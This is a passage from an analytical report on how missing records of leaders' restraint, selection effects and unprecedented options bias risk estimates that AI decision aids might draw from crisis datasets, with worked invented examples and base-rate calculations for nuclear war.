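None of the 67 variables that Brecher and Wilkenfeld list for each crisis records what leaders decided against. This omission is partly a choice, because ICB's coders do judge what calmed a crisis. They record whether involvement by the United States, the Soviet Union or international organizations made a crisis worse, had no effect or was the most important reason it eased, which requires some view of what would have happened without it. They could make a similar judgment about a leader's decision to reject an option wherever the archives are good enough.

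Both datasets leave out false alarms because they meet neither inclusion rule. There is no sign that Soviet leaders believed war was likely on the night of Petrov's alarm, and Brzezinski never made his call to Carter. Yeltsin may have held all three of the required beliefs for a few minutes in 1995, but Russia and Norway were not in a confrontation. MID requires a threat, display or use of force, and a faulty chip or a research rocket is none of these. A model trained only on these datasets would have no examples of a missile warning that turned out to be an error. If this gap affects the model at all, it probably makes a new warning look more credible than it should, which is a different mistake from underestimating the risk of responding to it.

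Secrecy also hides events that would otherwise qualify. The argument aboard B-59 became widely known only in 2002, 40 years after the crisis. ICB corrects old entries as information comes out, and Brecher and Wilkenfeld warn that new information sometimes changes a case substantially. But those corrections depend on which archives open. Scott Sagan found several American close calls through archives, interviews and freedom-of-information requests, and thought there were probably many more. Nobody has been able to do comparable work in China or North Korea. Data on restraint will therefore tend to make American leaders look more cautious than Chinese ones, whether or not they are. Secrecy also limits the records of recent crises. Douglass and colleagues note that the Cuban narrative includes details that were once classified, while the one on Crimea relies mainly on public reporting.

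Finally, some disputes end before they can enter the data. If two governments settle a quarrel before either makes a threat, MID does not record it. Whether MID records an actual incident may also depend on how the target reacts. *Data User Agreement*, a data page at the University of Alabama, describes a set of disputes that entered MID only through a protest, after someone had targeted private citizens. If a government let such an incident pass, MID might have no record of the incident or of the government's restraint.

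The International Crisis Behavior Project offers a separate dataset of "near crises", by Iakhnis and James, and another of 109 one-sided crises between 1918 and 1994, in which one state thought it was in a crisis and its adversary did not. States behaved significantly differently in one-sided crises than in ordinary ones, so the cases missing from the records may not resemble the recorded ones.

### Why recorded crises may be unusually dangerous

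In *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002) and earlier work, the political scientist James Fearon explained how this kind of selection affects research on deterrence, the attempt to prevent an action by threatening to punish or defeat it. He argues that states choose which crises to enter based on what they can see beforehand. If a country obviously cares about protecting an ally, a government that is only mildly interested in a fight will leave that ally alone. The governments that issue a challenge anyway are unusually determined, so a threat is less likely to stop them.

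This helps explain a puzzling result. Earlier researchers had found that once a crisis began, defenders' threats failed more often when they were formally allied with the state they were protecting. It looked as though alliances made deterrence weaker. Some invented numbers show how that could happen even if alliances work well:

| | Target has an ally | Target has no ally |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities to challenge | 100 | 100 |
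| Challenges, which enter the dataset | 10 | 60 |
| Wars | 7 | 15 |
| Wars per recorded crisis | 70% | 25% |
| Wars per opportunity | 7% | 15% |

Having an ally appears to make war almost three times as likely in the recorded crises, but across all 200 opportunities it cuts the number of wars by more than half. War is also much more common in the recorded crises, where 22 of 70 (31 percent) end in war, compared with 22 of the 200 opportunities (11 percent).

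This would make a decision aid overestimate the risk of escalation, which is the opposite of the main worry. Suppose a government with only a mild interest in a dispute asks how likely war is if it challenges a state that has an ally. The rate in the dataset is 70 percent, but that figure comes from the ten most determined challengers. A less determined government would be more likely to back down when the ally stood firm, so its risk is probably lower.

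Other features of the data also bias it toward escalation. ICB includes a case only if leaders already thought fighting was likely. For the years before 1993, the Correlates of War Project provides only "a subset of escalatory incidents", so for most of the Cold War the incident data omit the steps states took to de-escalate. An outcome model trained on those sequences would tend to overestimate escalation, and an imitation model would tend to recommend it. Automated coding can be even worse. Douglass and colleagues found that ICEWS, a dataset that software compiles from news reports, has 263 events labeled "Detonate Nuclear Weapons" between 1995 and 2019. There were far fewer real detonations in those years, and all of them were tests.

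Selection can make the recorded cases too dangerous or too safe, depending on why the other governments stayed out. In Fearon's argument, they stayed out because they cared less, so a model would overestimate the risk. If they stayed out because they saw a sign, missing from the records, that a challenge would end badly, a model would underestimate it.

Scholars can reduce the problem by listing every pair of states in every year, including the years with no dispute. *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) describes conflict data arranged by pair and year, which makes this easier. But such a list doesn't record why a year passed without a dispute. If India and Pakistan had no dispute in a given year, it could be because nobody considered a challenge or because a prime minister rejected a plan for war.

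## How does missing restraint distort an estimate of risk?

The missing cases can make an action look too safe or too dangerous, depending on why people held back. To make this precise, let *x* be the situation as the record describes it, including the states involved and what triggered the crisis. Let *u* be a hidden cue, something the decision-maker noticed but nobody wrote down. Let *a* be an action, here a limited strike, and *y* the outcome, here escalation.

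An outcome model trained on the record estimates P(y | x, a), the probability of escalation in the cases where someone chose to strike. Software that advises on whether to strike needs P(y | x, do(a)), the probability of escalation if someone imposed a strike on situations like *x* whatever the cue. Written out, with each sum running over the possible values of the cue, these are:

P(y | x, a) = Σ P(y | x, u, a) × P(u | x, a)

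P(y | x, do(a)) = Σ P(y | x, u, a) × P(u | x)

Both formulas average the same risks, but the upper one weights each cue by how common it was when people struck, and the lower one by how common it is in all situations that look like *x*.

### An invented example with 1,000 crises

Suppose commanders could order a limited strike in each of 1,000 crises that look identical in the record. Of these, 800 are stable, and a strike would lead to escalation 5 percent of the time. The other 200 are volatile, and a strike would lead to escalation 60 percent of the time. Commanders can partly tell the two kinds apart, perhaps from a diplomat's tone of voice, and they mostly avoid striking in the volatile ones.

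| | Stable | Volatile | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crises | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Risk of escalation after a strike | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| Strikes | 300 | 10 | 310 |
| Escalations after those strikes | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| Crises in which commanders declined | 500 | 190 | 690 |
| Escalations if they had struck there | 25 | 114 | 139 |

The record contains 310 strikes, 21 of which led to escalation, a rate of 6.8 percent. The true risk that a strike leads to escalation is 16 percent across all 1,000 crises. In the 690 crises where commanders declined to strike, it is 20.1 percent, about three times the recorded rate.

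Ordinary testing would not reveal the error. If developers set aside some of the recorded strikes and checked the model against them, they would find escalation in about 6.8 percent of those too, and the model would appear accurate. Adding more records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

Still, 6.8 percent is the right figure for predicting what happens when commanders strike on their own judgment, as they always have. It becomes dangerous when a commander who would otherwise have refused to strike is reassured by it and goes ahead.

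Something similar happens in social services, where cities with too little housing for homeless people often rank applicants with a risk score. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains that caseworkers also act on things they learn in conversation and never log. The people left without housing are then the ones who seemed more resilient to caseworkers. A score based on what later happens to them without help gives too low a priority to anyone with the unrecorded problems that used to prompt caseworkers to step in.

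### Copying the commanders

A model trained to copy the commanders would not learn their skill at avoiding the volatile crises, because all 1,000 crises look the same in the record. It learns only that commanders strike 31 percent of the time, so it strikes in 31 percent of the stable crises and 31 percent of the volatile ones. Those 248 strikes in stable crises and 62 in volatile ones cause about 50 escalations, while the commanders caused 21 with the same number of strikes.

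The result depends on how developers turn the model's probabilities into advice. If the software always recommended the most common choice, it would never recommend a strike, because commanders declined to strike 69 percent of the time. It would cause no escalations, but it would also advise against all 300 strikes commanders made in stable crises, whatever those strikes achieved.

This weakness is well known in research on imitation learning. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, note that popular methods assume the record includes everything the expert used to decide. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, gives the example of self-driving cars that have cameras but no microphones. Human drivers react to horns and screeching tires, so the training data for such a car includes sudden braking without the sound that explains it.

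An imitation model can also learn a false reason for an action. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes an imitator that learns to turn right whenever a certain reading points east because the expert did, although a gust of wind caused both the reading and the expert's turn. A crisis model could similarly learn that commanders hold back when an ambassador flies home, even though a private warning caused both the restraint and the departure. It would then give bad advice in a crisis where the ambassador went home for an unrelated reason, such as a funeral.

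Zhang and colleagues give a test, based on a diagram of what causes what, for whether copying can still match the expert's results despite the missing information. In the invented example, nothing in the record varies with the cue, so an imitator cannot infer the cue from it. In real crises, some recorded facts probably vary with what commanders noticed.

### What decides the direction of the error

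Now suppose commanders strike mainly when they are desperate, and desperation is most common in volatile crises, where fighting is already close to spreading. They strike in 100 of the 800 stable crises and 150 of the 200 volatile ones. The strikes lead to 5 escalations in the stable crises and 90 in the volatile ones, or 95 in 250 strikes. The recorded escalation rate is 38 percent, more than double the true risk of 16 percent. In the crises where commanders declined to strike, a strike would have led to escalation only 8.7 percent of the time.

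The same rule covers both examples. The recorded rate minus the true rate equals the covariance between the strike rate and the risk, divided by the overall strike rate. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. If commanders strike less often where the risk is greater, the covariance is negative and the record understates the risk. The opposite pattern makes the covariance positive, and the record overstates the risk.

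| How commanders choose | Strikes in 800 stable crises | Strikes in 200 volatile crises | Recorded rate | Compared with the true 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They avoid volatile crises | 300 | 10 | 6.8% | Too low |
| They never strike in volatile crises | 300 | 0 | 5% | Too low |
| They strike mainly when desperate | 100 | 150 | 38% | Too high |
| They ignore the cue | 248 | 62 | 16% | Correct |

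Commanders who ignore the cue cause more escalations but leave an accurate record, while those who read it perfectly cause the fewest escalations per strike and leave the most misleading record.

The error also disappears if the cue that made people hold back was unrelated to the danger, as may be true of some near misses. In Ryurik Ketov's account of the submarine B-59, a blocked stairway delayed the order for a nuclear torpedo. The blockage had nothing to do with how the Americans would have responded to the torpedo. Michael O'Hanlon attributes part of Kennedy's caution in 1962 to his memories of combat. Those memories would probably have made him cautious in any crisis, so that part of his caution would have been little evidence that this one was unusually dangerous.

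Arkhipov's restraint, in the same account by Ketov, fits neither pattern neatly. He called the captain back because he saw that the Americans were signaling rather than attacking. That showed firing was unnecessary, which is a separate question from how likely it was to start a war. If anything, a nuclear torpedo would have been more likely to start one because the Americans were not already attacking, though nobody can check this.

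Facts that the decision-maker did not know have a different effect. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish information that only the expert has from noise hidden from both expert and imitator. Kennedy did not know about the short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba, so they cannot have been his reason for refusing air strikes. Such facts make forecasts less certain, but they bias the record only if they are correlated with people's decisions for some other reason.

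Assuming that decision-makers are competent does not settle the direction of the distortion. Edmonds and colleagues make a similar assumption, which they call historical rationality, that people who had information missing from the record used it, on average, to make better decisions. This is plausible for caseworkers, whose job is to prevent homelessness, but commanders have aims other than avoiding escalation. A government that expects to lose its capital next week may reasonably accept a 60 percent risk of a wider war. Its decision would be rational by its own standards but would still make the recorded rate too high. James Fearon's argument that mostly the more determined governments start crises also suggests that the recorded rate is too high.

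The direction of the distortion therefore probably varies with the action. Commanders who expect to lose are more likely to order a desperate strike than to raise an alert during a NATO exercise. A model that grouped every "use of force" together, as the standard datasets tend to, could underestimate the risk of some actions and overestimate the risk of others.

### Selective labels and overlap

In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named the difficulty that arises when human decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would skip the hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. A "label" in machine learning is the outcome a model is supposed to predict, and here the judges' decisions determine which cases have one.

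Missing labels also make it hard to test software against people. Alexander D'Amour of Google DeepMind once helped a lender that wanted software to assess small loans. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), he recalls that the software was easy to check when it was stricter than the loan officers, because they had made the loan and the data showed whether the borrower repaid. When the software would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment data to check.

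Crisis records would also allow only a partial test of software that advises on strikes. Examiners could compare its warnings with the results of strikes that went ahead, but they could not check its advice to strike where commanders had refused, because there would be no result to compare. Those are the cases in which the advice would change what happens and a mistake could start a war.

Analysts can correct for the missing labels if the record contains the information that people acted on. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) treats such data as "missing at random", a statistical term meaning that the recorded facts fully account for which outcomes are missing. Suppose someone had marked each of the 1,000 crises as stable or volatile. Commanders struck in 300 of the 800 stable crises, so each of those strikes represents 2.67 crises. They struck in 10 of the 200 volatile ones, so each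 of those strikes represents 20. Weighting the 15 escalations in stable crises by 2.67 and the 6 in volatile crises by 20 gives 160 escalations in 1,000 crises, or the correct rate of 16 percent.

This calculation depends on *overlap*, which means that people took each action often enough in each kind of situation for analysts to estimate its results. Edmonds and colleagues require every action to have some minimum probability above zero in every situation. The ten strikes in volatile crises barely provide overlap. One more escalation among those ten would raise the estimated risk from 16 to 18 percent.

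If commanders had never struck in a volatile crisis, no weighting of the recorded cases could make up for the missing outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) examines kinds of case where experts always make the same choice. A model trained only on observed outcomes has to extrapolate to those cases, and may do so wrongly. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on both conditions, recorded reasons and strict overlap, to get a single figure. Where a judge saw more than the record contains, the paper can only narrow the answer to a range.

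Overlap fails completely for the most dangerous options in the history of near misses, because nobody has ever taken them. No government has launched nuclear missiles in response to a false alarm, so even with a perfect account of everything Petrov knew, we could only guess at the risk of a launch.

A rough record of the cue also helps less than one might expect. Suppose coders read the archives and marked each crisis as stable or volatile, but mislabeled one in five of each kind. They would mark 320 crises as volatile, and half of those would be stable. Commanders struck far more often in the stable half, so most recorded strikes in the group marked volatile would still be fairly safe. Weighting the results as before would give an overall risk estimate of 7.4 percent, hardly better than the original 6.8. An imitation model given the same marks would cause about 42 escalations, down from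 50.

### How large the error is in practice

Court data give some idea of how large the error can be in real cases. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) examines 567,687 bail cases in New York City. Judges released 72 percent of the defendants, and 30.3 percent of those released missed a court date or were arrested again. A conventional model trained on the released defendants predicted a rate of 32.7 percent for all defendants, because the detained ones looked riskier in the recorded data.

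That difference of 2.4 percentage points reflects only what was on paper, such as charges and past convictions. To account for what judges noticed in person, Arnold and colleagues relied on the court schedule, which assigned judges almost at random. Some judges released 85 percent or more of their defendants, which gave a good idea of what would happen if judges released everyone. Correcting for the missing outcomes reduced the model's average squared error by about 12.5 percent. That improvement is useful but far smaller than the gap between 6.8 and 16 percent. However, the New York record has 410,479 releases to learn from, and no crisis dataset has close to that many strikes.

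A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests that software does not always err on the reckless side. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, showed a judge an algorithm's recommendations in a randomly chosen set of bail hearings. The judge went against the algorithm in just over 30 percent of cases, and the algorithm was usually the harsher of the two. If it had replaced the judge, it would have made more mistakes, especially by demanding cash bail from people who would not have offended.

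The judge may well have had information that the algorithm lacked, since its scores use only nine factors, which cover the defendant's criminal history and age. But if so, the missing information made the software too cautious. The local tolerance for risk, which is part of the formula for the software's recommendations, may also explain their harshness. A military decision aid would have a risk threshold too, and a strict one could hide an underestimate of the danger.

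### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example of a model misled by good care comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one system learned that asthma *lowers* a patient's risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often than the others, because doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well.

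A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had kept such patients alive. The most accurate models, neural networks, had almost certainly learned the same pattern. On one dataset, a neural network rated a patient who died as riskier than one who survived 86 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for logistic regression, a simpler method. The researchers chose logistic regression anyway because they could read its weights and correct them. They worried that the neural networks had learned other errors of this kind that nobody would notice.

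Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer, readable model on records of 14,199 of these patients, about 11 percent of whom had died. It again learned the asthma pattern, and it also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk. The researchers suspected that earlier or more aggressive care explained those two patterns too.

*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) separates decisions that hide the outcome altogether, as detention does in the bail problem, from decisions that change the outcome. The pneumonia problem is of the second kind, and the difference matters for crises. The records showed which patients had asthma and what happened to every patient, but the model took no account of treatment. It therefore predicted how patients fare under the usual care, when the hospital wanted to know how they would fare without it.

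Careful handling may do the same for the record of a crisis. A model might infer from ICB's row for Able Archer that nuclear exercises are safe, even if they are safe only when someone like Perroots advises against raising the alert. But the parallel holds only if the restraint made a difference. If Simon Miles is right that there was no war scare in Moscow, there was less danger for Perroots to avert, and the model's inference would be closer to correct.

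In a later slide presentation, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the uncorrected pneumonia model right for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under normal care. He says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Similarly, an uncorrected model of crises can help an analyst predict whether a crisis will end in war if leaders behave as they usually do, but it needs repair before a commander uses it to decide whether to strike.

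Once someone had spotted the problem in the pneumonia model, the researchers could easily fix it by deleting the asthma term or changing its sign, because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous. Nobody knows as well what an American alert would have done in November 1983.

### Options that nobody has tried

Another error can arise without any hidden cue, when software uses a log of past decisions to find the best action. Developers call this offline reinforcement learning, "offline" because the software cannot try actions for itself. The software assigns each action in each situation a value, which is the total reward expected from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. Developers define the reward, for example by giving points for a favorable settlement and subtracting many for escalation.

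A common method, Q-learning, repeatedly moves each value toward a target:

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Q(s′, a′) is the current estimate of the value of action a′ in the next situation, s′. The "max" picks the action with the highest estimate, even if nobody in the log ever took that action. In that case, the estimate is an extrapolation. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) warns that such an estimate may be "arbitrarily bad".

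Errors in extrapolation can go either way, but choosing the option with the lowest estimated risk favors errors that are too optimistic. Suppose a well-documented option carries a 20 percent risk of escalation and five untried options each carry 30 percent. Suppose also that the model's errors on the untried options are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Software that picked the lowest estimate would then recommend a riskier option 58 percent of the time, because at least one untried option would look safer than the documented one, even though the estimates for each option were right on average.

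The error then spreads to earlier decisions because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the overestimate becomes part of their training targets. If the software overrates a strike that nobody has tried, it will also overrate an ultimatum that leads up to the strike, even if the log contains many real ultimatums.

Software that could act would correct its estimate of an overrated action after trying it and getting a bad result. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) points out that this correction is absent offline, when software learns only from existing records, and that the problem is worse when data are scarce. Both conditions apply to crises, since no government would order a strike to improve its software's estimates.

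A decision aid can make this error when people ask it to pick the best of several options. If a commander proposes a single option and the software estimates its risk, selection can't make that estimate too optimistic. The error grows as the software compares more options, and Air Force planners already use AI to explore courses of action.

Developers know about the problem and have ways to counter it, though *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as difficult to solve. It proposes favoring actions whose values the model can estimate with more confidence. In a crisis, this would steer software away from options that people had always refused, including any they had refused for no good reason.

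## What can a history without nuclear war say about the chance of one?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Anyone estimating the chance of nuclear war therefore has about 81 years of data and no cases. Software that used the observed frequency as its estimate would put the risk at zero, however close countries had come to nuclear war in that time.

### What 81 quiet years can rule out

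Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is the same every year, and one year's events don't affect the next year's. Call that yearly chance *p*. The chance of getting through *n* years without a war is then (1 − p)^n. To find the largest *p* that is still plausible, statisticians commonly ask which value would give the actual run of quiet years only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

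If the annual chance of nuclear war is constant, 81 years without one give a 95 percent upper bound of 3.6 percent on that chance. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) made the same calculation in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* for the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 and got 8 percent. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of years, gives 3.7 percent for 81 years. Strictly, the shortcut gives a bound on the average number of wars per year rather than the chance of at least one, but the two are almost equal when small.

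This figure is a ceiling, and lower risks fit the data better:

| Constant yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without a war |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.33% | 76% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3% | 8% |
| 3.6% | 5% |

The run of years without nuclear war is only about twice as likely if the annual risk is 0.1 percent as if it is 1 percent, so it is weak evidence for choosing between two figures that differ by a factor of ten. Lowering the upper limit on the risk to 0.1 percent by this method would take almost 3,000 years without nuclear war.

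The risk has not been constant. Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10 percent of all the risk since 1955. The 3.7 percent figure is still a limit on the average rate over the whole period, but it can't be used to estimate the risk in a particular month, which is what a commander in a crisis needs to know.

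The same formula works for alarms. Suppose that since 1945 there have been 20 alarms that would have led to a nuclear launch if nobody had refused, and that somebody refused every time. If the alarms were independent and equally dangerous, and the list is complete, this record is compatible with a chance of up to 14 percent per alarm that nobody refuses.

The number 20 is invented, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as an alarm. Barrett and colleagues give figures for the American warning system from 1977 to 1983. When one type of sensor picked up a possible attack, operators held a "missile display conference" to check it, which happened 999 times. When a second type of sensor seemed to confirm the attack, officers held a "threat assessment conference", which happened six times. None led to a launch. Counting all 999 gives a maximum failure rate of 0.3 percent, and counting only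 the six gives 39 percent. The 0.3 percent figure is less reassuring than it looks because so few of the 999 signals got past the first check.

An analyst who needs a single estimate rather than a ceiling has to add an assumption. For events that have never happened, Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then give more weight to the values that best fit the record. After *n* refusals and no failures, the average is 1/(n + 2), or 4.5 percent for 20 refusals. But they know of only one false alarm that led a president to consider an immediate launch, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. For a single refusal, the formula gives 33 percent, which comes almost entirely from the starting assumption. Any software that estimates the risk of something unprecedented has to make a similar assumption, which its users may not be able to see.

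### How near misses add information

Hellman tries to learn more from the same history by looking at how close each year came to nuclear war. He compares every year since 1955 to a coin toss, with heads for a nuclear war and tails for none. When he wrote, the coin had come up tails 66 times in a row. If it had fallen flat each time, that would suggest it was heavily weighted toward tails. If it sometimes teetered on its edge first, heads is more likely than the results alone would suggest.

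Engineers can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened by estimating the chance of each step that would lead to it. Before July 2000, nobody had died in a Concorde crash. But Concorde's tires had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of Concorde's tire failures had punctured a fuel tank. In the fatal accident, a burst tire punctured a tank, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. An analyst could have measured the rates of tire failure and tank puncture beforehand, and used fires on other aircraft to make a rough estimate for the remaining steps.

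The later steps toward nuclear war depend on what people would have decided, and even those who were present disagreed about the risk. According to his speechwriter, Kennedy put the odds of war in October 1962 at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. Another adviser, Douglas Dillon, said they had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange. One such crisis in 66 years is a rate of about 1.5 percent a year. If a third of such crises led to nuclear war, they would add 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk. If one in 100 did, as Bundy's estimate implies, they would add 0.015 percentage points.

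Hellman estimates the chance of nuclear war at about 1 percent a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3 percent. He considers 10 percent a year too high because the world has survived 66 years. He considers 0.1 percent too low because it would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years. That period would include some 15 crises like the one in 1962, and he expects that at least one of them would lead to nuclear war. If each crisis has a one in three chance of leading to war, he is surely right, because the odds of surviving all 15 are about 0.2 percent. But the odds of surviving are 86 percent if the chance is one in 100, and then his argument against 0.1 percent fails. The lower end of his estimate therefore depends on a view closer to Kennedy's than to Bundy's.

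If the risk of nuclear war stayed at 1 percent a year for 85 years, a child born today would have a more than even chance of experiencing one. In *Reflections*, a later chapter of the same book, Scouras doubts that anyone can project nuclear risk that far ahead. He points out that the main perceived threat has changed repeatedly since the Cold War, and suggests that estimates for more than about a decade ahead deserve little confidence.

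Some of Hellman's inputs are very rough. He suggests a 25 percent chance that the submarine B-59 would have fired its nuclear torpedo, because one of the two officers involved wanted to use it. Counting officers is a poor way to estimate that chance if, as Ryurik Ketov said, a blocked stairway helped decide the outcome.

### From a false alarm to a launch

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, cover a much wider range of possibilities. They describe 14 ways a nuclear war could start and list 60 historical incidents, one of which is the actual use of nuclear weapons in 1945. In six of the scenarios, a government knowingly strikes first, after a crisis or conventional war escalates. In the other eight, it wrongly believes that another state has already attacked it. Their basic equation is:

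rate of nuclear war = (rate of threats × chance that a threat leads to a first strike) + (rate of false beliefs × chance that a false belief leads to a strike)

They don't put numbers into the equation, because turning the incidents into probabilities would require judging how close each one came to nuclear war, which they call "a matter of subtle historical interpretation" on which experts disagree. They also reject estimating the annual probability by dividing one nuclear war by the 72 years since 1945, because only one country had nuclear weapons in 1945 and it had no nuclear retaliation to fear. Their list, like other records of near misses, probably leans toward American incidents.

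Barrett and colleagues estimate the yearly chance of nuclear war, but only for wars between the United States and Russia that begin with a mistaken warning. Their model follows a false alarm from the first sensor to the president's decision. They give each step a range of possible values and run the model 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. The average result is 2 percent a year. A minority of runs with very high risk raise the average above the median, which is 0.9 percent, and 90 percent of the results fall between 0.02 and 7 percent. If they assume that leaders would never believe a false alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3 percent.

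The median is close to Hellman's 1 percent, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Hellman's figure covers all causes of nuclear war, while the median estimate covers only false alarms. The median also relies on crisis frequencies from Hellman's earlier work, so the two estimates are not independent.

In the model, fewer false alarms do not reduce the risk in proportion. The model uses past alarms that officers stopped as evidence that officers will stop future ones. If there had been fewer, it would assign each new alarm a higher chance of reaching the president. Part of the estimated risk therefore comes from having few observations of how officers handle alarms. Giving leaders more time makes a clearer difference. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, warnings of an attack would come earlier, and the median estimate of the risk would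 fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent.

Scouras considers the range from 0.02 to 7 percent useful despite its width, because if experts really are this uncertain, nobody has good grounds for confidence that the risk is low. He has more reservations about the method, which has worked best for engineered systems such as power stations. People adapt, and nobody can list all their possible decisions in advance.

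### Why refusals affect the base rate

For alarms alone, the calculation comes down to:

war rate = alarm rate × chance that nobody refuses

The results below are for one dangerous alarm every four years, or about 20 since 1945. The figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how often such alarms occur or how reliably people refuse to act on them.

| Share of alarms that somebody refuses | Wars per year | Chance that somebody refuses all 20 |
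|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.25% | 82% |
| 95% | 1.25% | 36% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 12% |
| 80% | 5% | 1% |

Twenty refusals in a row would be very unlikely if people refused only 80 percent of the time, so the record is evidence that they refused more often than that. But that evidence covers only the officers, leaders and equipment of the past 81 years. If a new decision aid made people more likely to believe an alarm, and the refusal rate fell from 95 to 80 percent, the yearly risk of nuclear war would quadruple even if the number of alarms stayed the same. There would still be about a 60 percent chance of no nuclear war in the first ten years, so the people using the software would probably not notice a problem.

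A good decision aid could make the world safer just as invisibly. If it raised the refusal rate from 95 to 99 percent, the risk would fall by four-fifths. It could also catch false alarms before they reached anyone. But if it halved the number of alarms that reached people while the refusal rate fell to 80 percent, the yearly risk would be 2.5 percent, twice the original figure.

A single refusal rate also hides the difference between calm periods and crises. Barrett and colleagues take a 2 percent chance of a US-Russian crisis as the most likely value for any given year, and assume that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. Yet crises account for about half of the total risk in their model. To explain part of this, they quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about Soviet intentions, and that any two of the three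 were enough for a confident warning. In a crisis, intelligence might already point to an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce such a warning. A refusal rate based mostly on alarms in quiet years would probably be too high for a crisis.

### Luck or control?

Historians and political scientists disagree about why the refusals happened, and so about whether to expect more of them. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that none came close to nuclear war. He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons were prudent. Lewis and colleagues, by contrast, think the world has been lucky.

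Both accounts include people who held back, but they differ on whether someone else in the same post would have done so too. Petrov's decision shows that the system was working if most trained officers would also have doubted a warning of five missiles. But if most would have reported an attack, and a report could have led to a launch, the world was lucky that he was on duty.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used the American close calls to compare two theories about whether organizations can handle dangerous technology safely. The first is that they can if they have backups, good training and the habit of learning from mistakes. The second, normal accident theory, is that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and that leave little time to intervene. Sagan argued that the close calls fit normal accident theory better,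 and that safety procedures often mattered less to the outcome than individual common sense, Soviet restraint and luck.

The same accident with a nuclear weapon can be read as evidence of good safeguards or of luck. In January 1961, a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. Baum and colleagues report that five of the six safety devices on one of them failed. The sixth held, which supports the case for backups, but it was the only one left, which suggests luck. In September 1980, a falling socket punctured a missile's fuel tank in Arkansas. The explosion threw out the warhead, but its safety features worked. Arms Control Wonk (2019), a blog on nuclear policy, points out that none of the many serious accidents with nuclear weapons has set one off, and questions whether luck could explain that. This record is decent evidence that the devices are reliable,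 but much weaker evidence about the judgment of presidents and submarine captains, who have faced fewer tests under more varied conditions.

In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas (2020) argues that scholars have not accounted for the part luck played in avoiding nuclear war, although policymakers and military leaders have long acknowledged it. He attributes this omission to a "survivability bias" in nuclear scholarship. His earlier article, *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (Pelopidas, 2017), argues that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. It also challenges the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution.

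If historians assume that leaders had control of crises that ended peacefully, a language model trained on their writing may learn to assume the same. But its training text will probably also include many accounts of narrow escapes.

The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*, which is critical of nuclear alarmism, takes a third position, that nobody should claim to know why a nuclear war has not happened, since scholars still disagree about what caused the First World War despite millions of pages of documents. The table of refusal rates suggests much the same. Twenty refusals in a row are only about 2.3 times as likely at a refusal rate of 99 percent as at 95 percent, although the lower rate means five times as many wars. Someone on either side of the argument could therefore reasonably keep their view.

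### How people interpret a narrow escape

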